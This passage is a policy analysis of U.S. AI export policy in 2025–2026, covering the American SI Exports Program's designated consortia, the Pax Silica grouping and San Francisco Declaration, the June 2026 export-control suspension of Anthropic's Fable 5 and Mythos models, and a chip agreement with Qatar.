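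The exception also bears on the administration's claim to be offering sovereign AI, which usually means AI capacity that a country controls itself, though people disagree about how much control the term requires. The International Trade Administration's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals for American AI Exports* (2026) quotes Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on sharing "a trusted, sovereign AI stack with the world". Applicants had to say who would own and operate the package, but the call for proposals did not require the buyer's country to own or operate any part of it. A country could host a data center and still depend on American companies for the models, the updates and the people who keep it running.

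### What designation is worth

The Commerce Department's decision to accept a package is called designation. It puts the package on what the U.S. Department of Commerce describes on the program's website as the "menu" that American officials will offer to foreign buyers. A designated package is to receive one or more of these benefits, when officials consider it in the American interest:

- introductions to foreign governments and support in pursuing particular sales,
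- a place at the program's events,
- priority in the review of export license applications connected with a sale,
- priority referral to federal agencies that offer financing, which then apply their own rules.

The department expressly did not guarantee an export license, financing, insurance or any other federal support. It did not promise a consortium any particular form of advocacy, or that a foreign customer would choose its package. It remained free to support a rival consortium or a company outside the program.

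Governments usually attach such disclaimers to support for exporters, and the department could not reasonably have promised to license a chip sale before knowing the buyer. For partners, though, the lack of a guaranteed license is a serious problem. A health ministry could choose one of the official packages, plan its budget around it, and then wait months for the chips or never get them. The Commerce Department can also restrict models that are already in use, as it did with two of Anthropic's in June 2026. The listed benefits go to the sellers, and a buyer gains only indirectly, through a faster license or a cheaper loan.

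### The first 33 consortia

Companies had submitted 78 applications by the deadline of 30 June 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps of the American AI Exports* (2026). The Commerce Department had planned to check each application within 14 business days and decide on it within another 60 days, so even consortia that applied on the last day could have expected an answer by about 20 September. The department announced its first choices on 16 November.

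It designated 33 consortia. Several companies lead more than one, and IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) counted 19 different anchor companies, including Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake. IANS also noted that selection gives a group access to government support but is not an export contract.

Salesforce, one of the largest suppliers of business software, leads another consortium. According to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026), its package runs on Salesforce's own cloud architecture, with AI agents that use both Salesforce's models and those of other developers. Armada, a more specialized company that markets itself on local control and calls itself a "Sovereign SI Infrastructure company", announced that it had also been chosen (Armada, 2026).

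The department opened the on-demand route on 30 November, eight months after the first call. Companies can now apply for support with a single deal and need to supply only the layers the customer wants. This may suit many partners better than the menu, because a country that already has data centers, or a national model it wants to use, has little reason to buy a complete stack.

Governments with enough money can also get Washington's help buying American technology outside these two routes, by negotiating directly. Qatar did so for tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026).

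### From AI to SI

By the November announcement, the program had become the American SI Exports Program. SI stands for "Super Intelligence", which replaced "Artificial Intelligence" in all executive departments and agencies under an order Trump signed on 29 September 2026, as the White House announced that day. The Commerce Department's gateway for AI exporters became the National SI Center, although the International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026) page kept a picture labeled with the old name.

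In early December, Trump explained the change to "superintelligence". He said, "It's not artificial, it's super," and called the new term much more accurate, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). Giella found that some agencies were still using "AI".

AI companies and researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that exceeds human abilities in nearly every field. Companies had applied to the export program months before the order, under rules that contained nothing about such abilities, and the change of name added nothing to their packages. Foreign officials who read that Washington is exporting "super intelligence" could still easily take it as a claim about what the products can do.

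Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that the order gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. Dickey explained in *AI by any other name?* that the old definitions apply until the law changes. A foreign buyer may therefore see "SI" in the sales material and "AI" in the regulations that govern the sale.

### Would the companies have sold anyway?

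Two critics of the program, Winter-Levy and Tawil, worried that the government might simply endorse deals that industry would make without it. The first list partly supports this concern. Microsoft and IBM have sold to foreign governments for decades, and Salesforce, according to Stan, says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. If such a company uses the program to complete a sale it was about to make, American taxpayers pay for the help and the partner gets a product it could already have bought.

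The April rules partly addressed the concern. Applicants had to describe their foreign competition in each target market. The department also said that a proposal would generally be stronger if demand already existed and American support could sway a buyer who was choosing between American technology and that of a country of concern. This is close to a test of whether the government's help would make a difference. But it was only a preference, and the department could still designate a package for any foreign market.

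Officials also had aims beyond individual sales. William Kimmitt, the under secretary in charge of the program, wanted the world's next AI infrastructure to rest on "American technology, standards, and values", and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spoke of deeper ties with allies and partners. Companies cannot speed up their own export licenses or offer federal loans, and a government with few technical staff may find it useful to compare complete packages that American officials have reviewed. These reasons are fairly persuasive for poorer countries and for companies with little presence abroad, but much weaker for a sale by Microsoft to a rich ally.

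The department could reduce the problem by reserving loans and diplomatic support for sales that face a subsidized Chinese bid or that private lenders will not finance. The on-demand route makes this test easier to apply, because officials will know the customer, the competitor and the funding gap before they decide. But it will also attract companies whose deals are nearly complete, which need the least help. The department could also publish how many contracts result from designation, and on what terms.

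## Access granted and withdrawn, December 2025 to December 2026

While the Commerce Department was still designing its export program, the State Department began organizing the countries that supply the minerals, machines and chips behind AI. It named the grouping Pax Silica, a play on silicon and the Pax Romana. The United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea signed the founding declaration in December 2025, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the Washington think tank ITIF. Taiwan, which makes most of the chips, had only guest status, as did Canada and the EU, according to *Pax Silica*, by the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank.

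### What the members signed

The signatories invoked Trump's wish for American-led economic diplomacy and lasting economic alliances, according to the text reproduced in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*. They also agreed that economic security required "reducing excessive dependencies", according to a copy from the Government of Lithuania. Most important for buyers, they said they would "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology. They promised only to try, gave no quantities or dates, and did not say who would decide which partners to trust.

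Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who runs Pax Silica, said at the Hudson Institute in January 2026 that its purpose was to give the United States the best technology, make American-led systems "the global default", and secure the country's supply chains. He also warned that America's opponents were using dependency "as a leash". Like Sullivan's warning about Chinese infrastructure, this warning also applies to American systems.

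Argentina, Germany and the Netherlands joined Pax Silica in late June, as IANS's *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026) reported from a summit in Washington. The EU signed the same week, and by August ITIF counted 25 signatories. The Dutch signature was especially useful to Washington because ASML, which makes lithography machines, is a Dutch company.

At the June summit the State Department also presented a looser statement on AI opportunity, which 35 countries signed. They committed to policies that favor growth over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Vance had asked for this approach in Paris sixteen months earlier, but had not offered a text.

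By August American officials were considering whether to make the 35 countries choose between the American grouping and China's rival AI framework. Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to those countries, and *Pax Silica* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the letter in detail. The officials who wrote it did not name China, but their message was that the countries could not belong to both. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," they wrote. Kazakhstan, which has large reserves of minerals that chipmakers need, had just joined both.

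Reuters could not establish when the department would send the letter, or whether it would change the wording first. Pax Silica is non-binding, so a country that ignored the letter would not break a treaty. It might miss out on joint investments, and the Commerce Department might hold the decision against it when it next applied for chips.

### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a second, more detailed text at a Pax Silica retreat in San Francisco. The partners were Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates (Combs 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*).

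The governments agreed on a common framework for identifying sensitive technology and critical infrastructure and pledged to protect them jointly, according to the State Department's release, which Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) quotes at length. Sensitive technology includes software, materials and manufacturing know-how that hostile actors could use for military or economic advantage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, energy networks and logistics systems. The governments called for stronger enforcement of national rules protecting both, and proposed five working groups on innovation policy, SI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and SI security.

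In most of these undertakings, the signatories promised to protect technology, much as the White House had asked allies to do in the Action Plan. They were vaguer about what they would get in return. They stressed the importance of mutually beneficial access to new technologies, which leaves each government to negotiate with Washington for its own chips and models.

No EU country signed, not even Germany or the Netherlands, which had joined Pax Silica in June. Canada, Norway, New Zealand and Taiwan did not sign either. The department called the event a "Founders Retreat", but three of the partners, India, Qatar and the Emirates, were not among the seven founders, so founder status does not explain the selection. Only four of the nine partners (Australia, Britain, Japan and South Korea) had been in the diffusion rule's first group, and the other five had been in the middle group.

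Little of the money for Pax Silica is firmly committed. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), from a small outlet that follows federal agencies, traced two sums:

- In March the State Department said it intended to put $250 million of foreign assistance into a Pax Silica Fund, and that it would work with Congress on this. The outlet found no record of how much, if anything, Congress had appropriated or the department had spent.
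- In August the department invited bids, worth up to $50 million, for a system that uses AI to check cargo, starting in Panama. The public listing gave the program's estimated total funding as $0, and by mid-November the outlet had not been able to confirm a winner.

IANS had reported in June that the department was committing $50 million in assistance, which may be the same $50 million. Even if Congress approves all the funding, the sums are small for an industry in which one country's chip order can cost tens of billions of dollars.

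### Nineteen days in June

In February 2026, at the AI Impact Summit in India, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, offered to help other countries achieve strategic autonomy. Kerry (2026) recalls the offer in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*. But a White House adviser said the United States "totally" rejects global AI governance, a statement that appears in a headline in New India Abroad's *US pushes Pax Silica in AI era pivot*. The two positions are compatible if autonomy means that each country makes its own bargain with American suppliers. However, a country without common rules to appeal to depends heavily on those suppliers and on the government that licenses them, as the Commerce Department demonstrated four months later.

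In April the American AI company Anthropic had released its Mythos model only to selected companies and agencies, because it considered the model too good at finding software weaknesses to release more widely. In early June Anthropic offered the EU access after weeks of negotiations, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Anthropic also released Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards to keep users from using the underlying model's hacking abilities. Mythos 5, the same model without some of those safeguards, was for selected defenders.

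Anthropic received an export control directive at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. The directive required it to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and those on its staff. American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. Its older models stayed available.

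The law firm Greenberg Traurig wrote in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* that it knew of no earlier American use of export controls of this kind. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reported a warning from the research firm Gartner that a government would probably again block a model that customers were already using.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. The company answered that the technique was narrow, that the demonstration it had reviewed found only minor, known flaws, and that other public models could find them too. It had an obvious interest in this account, since it had just filed for a stock market listing. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, recorded suspicions that the administration was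 punishing a company it had been fighting since the winter over military uses of AI. But that same month officials also got OpenAI to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 models, which suggests a broader worry.

Helberg defended the order in July, telling Seth (2026) that Washington did not want cyberattacks on its own critical infrastructure "or the critical infrastructure of our allies" (*Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep*). That is a reasonable fear, because criminals with a jailbroken model could attack a German hospital as easily as an American one. But it does not explain why the order was based on nationality. An American criminal could use the same jailbreak, and the German hospital's security staff lost a tool for finding vulnerabilities before attackers do. Perhaps officials used export controls, which apply to foreigners, because they were the quickest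 legal power available.

The government restored access in stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). All of these partners were American, according to Chatham House. For a few days, some Americans therefore had a defensive tool that every ally lacked. The ban also covered the British staff of Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

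On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on procedures for these and future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Foreign customers were not party to these terms but could lose the models again if Anthropic broke them.

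### How allies responded

The European Commission began assessing the effects on European users and warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory", according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, who had protested the chip limits in 2025, called the cutoff "another wake-up call". Shamir's *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) reports that politicians in France and the Netherlands as far apart as Gabriel Attal, Jordan Bardella and Geert Wilders demanded AI sovereignty. Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* reported similar alarm in Britain and Canada, where public figures described access to frontier models as critical infrastructure.

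The Emirates made a more specific request. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister, told Axios that he wanted trusted partners "included in the process" so that they could apply similar standards, "rather than having something that gets imposed" (*Trump puts allies on notice*, 2026). At the G7 summit in France that month, governments discussed a scheme to give trusted partners access to the most capable models. Chatham House expected such a scheme to make the countries it left out more worried about a security gap.

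No ally or partner broke with Washington over the ban. European officials were angry at losing American models, and their first response was to try to get them back. The EU joined Pax Silica less than two weeks after the ban began, while it was still in force. On 1 July a Commission spokesman said the EU wanted to intensify its talks with Anthropic about Mythos, but that "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation".

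### Dean Ball's objection

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, criticized the order in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026). He argued that a government willing to abruptly and arbitrarily remove America's best models from all foreign use could no longer be following the strategy behind its export program. A White House spokesman replied that the administration was trying to "balance" innovation and national security.

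Ball's claim went too far as a description of what officials believed. The Commerce Department continued the program and designated 33 consortia in November. Joseph Hoefer, who advises companies on AI policy at a lobbying firm, had told Axios that the ban might be a one-off and that the program was still worth joining. But the applicants were sellers, and Ball's point is stronger when applied to buyers. An industry source said in the same Axios report that customers would hesitate to commit to American AI if they thought Washington could disable it.

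### New terms for chips

On the day of the San Francisco signing, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a Bureau of Industry and Security rule on renting chips over the internet. A Chinese company that cannot import an advanced chip may still be able to use one remotely, in a data center in a third country. Officials wrote the rule to bring controls on remote access closer to those on shipments. It affects partners directly because the data centers are on their territory and they would lose some customers. The bureau issued it as an interim final rule, which American agencies generally use to put a rule into effect before dealing with public comments.

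Eight days later the U.S. Department of Commerce announced the agreement with Qatar. It will authorize exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 for data centers in Qatar that American companies operate. Qatar accepted requirements on physical security, remote access and checks on customers, and the Bureau of Industry and Security will monitor compliance.

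Under the diffusion rule, all ordinary buyers in Qatar together could have bought about 50,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100 from 2025 to 2027, or 100,000 if the government had reached an agreement with Washington. QAI's share is one to two times that limit. Qatar's total is three to six times the limit, but this is a less useful comparison because Biden's officials did not count the chips of vetted American cloud companies toward a country's limit. Some or all of the other 200,000 chips might therefore have gone to Qatar anyway.

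Even that comparison is rough, because the diffusion rule capped computing power, while the Qatar agreement caps the number of chips. If QAI buys chips twice as powerful as the H100, its 100,000 chips will have the computing power of 200,000 H100s, or four times the basic limit. The computing power Qatar is allowed therefore grows as chips improve, which it would not have done under Biden's rule. Qatar also has about two years to use its allowance, while the diffusion rule's limits covered three.

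### One policy, or a reason to hedge

Ryan Fedasiuk, a former State Department adviser on China, argues that the controls and the exports serve one policy of supplying friends and denying China. The events of November fit this argument well. In little more than a week, Washington restricted remote access, won promises from nine partners to protect sensitive technology, and agreed to supply one of them with hundreds of thousands of chips. The conditions in Qatar serve both aims, since the country gets its chips by agreeing to control who uses them. If Fedasiuk is right, a partner that keeps Chinese users out can expect a steady supply.

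The June ban is harder to reconcile with Fedasiuk's reading. The Commerce Department treated Britain exactly as it treated China, although its own diffusion rule had favored allies with a list of 18 trusted places. Ball was exasperated that an administration in favor of selling advanced chips to China would ban Britain from using American models. The ban could still fit Fedasiuk's reading if it was an emergency measure, and the department did lift it within three weeks. Even so, a foreign ministry or bank that builds its systems on an American model has to plan for losing access in an emergency.

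Many people therefore drew the opposite conclusion, that partners have a reason to build their own AI or buy it elsewhere because Washington can end their access at will. Kerry, who was acting commerce secretary under Barack Obama, reports that some 46 countries are putting public money into about 135 sovereign AI projects in 2026. Many of these governments had older motives, including industrial policy and security, so the figure mostly reflects an ambition that existed before the events of June made it more urgent.

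Kerry compares the episode to 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance led Germany's chancellor, Angela Merkel, to call for a European internet. The European Union's highest court later struck down two agreements on transferring data to the United States. Yet American companies still dominate European cloud computing. The comparison suggests that allies may respond to a loss of trust with years of lawsuits and regulation while continuing to buy American technology.

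Trust in the United States to regulate AI was already low before the ban. In a 25-country Pew Research Center survey published in October 2025, a median of 37 percent of adults trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 53 percent for the EU and 27 percent for China. People who distrust American regulation may still be willing to use an American chatbot, however, and the survey was too early to measure any effect of the cutoff.

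Partners can replace some layers of the American AI stack more easily than others. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Axios that Chinese models, especially open ones, would be an attractive backup for some purposes. A government that has downloaded an open model can keep running it whatever Washington or Beijing decides. But Leicht did not think any country, including China, was close enough to the United States in chips or data centers to make the administration hesitate. So the June ban affected models, for which many users could find a substitute, if not an equal one, while the chips that Washington was offering in November had hardly any substitutes.

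The most likely response is therefore partial. A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, told Axios that governments were deciding to join Pax Silica, work with American suppliers where they could, and "build around what we can't". Cohere sells models to customers who want an alternative to the American giants, so Bhadelia has a commercial interest in this claim, but it matches what the EU did in June. Europe also has some leverage through ASML. The Elcano Royal Institute doubts that Europe can use it well, because the EU has no cohesive semiconductor policy and Washington finds a divided Europe easier to deal with.
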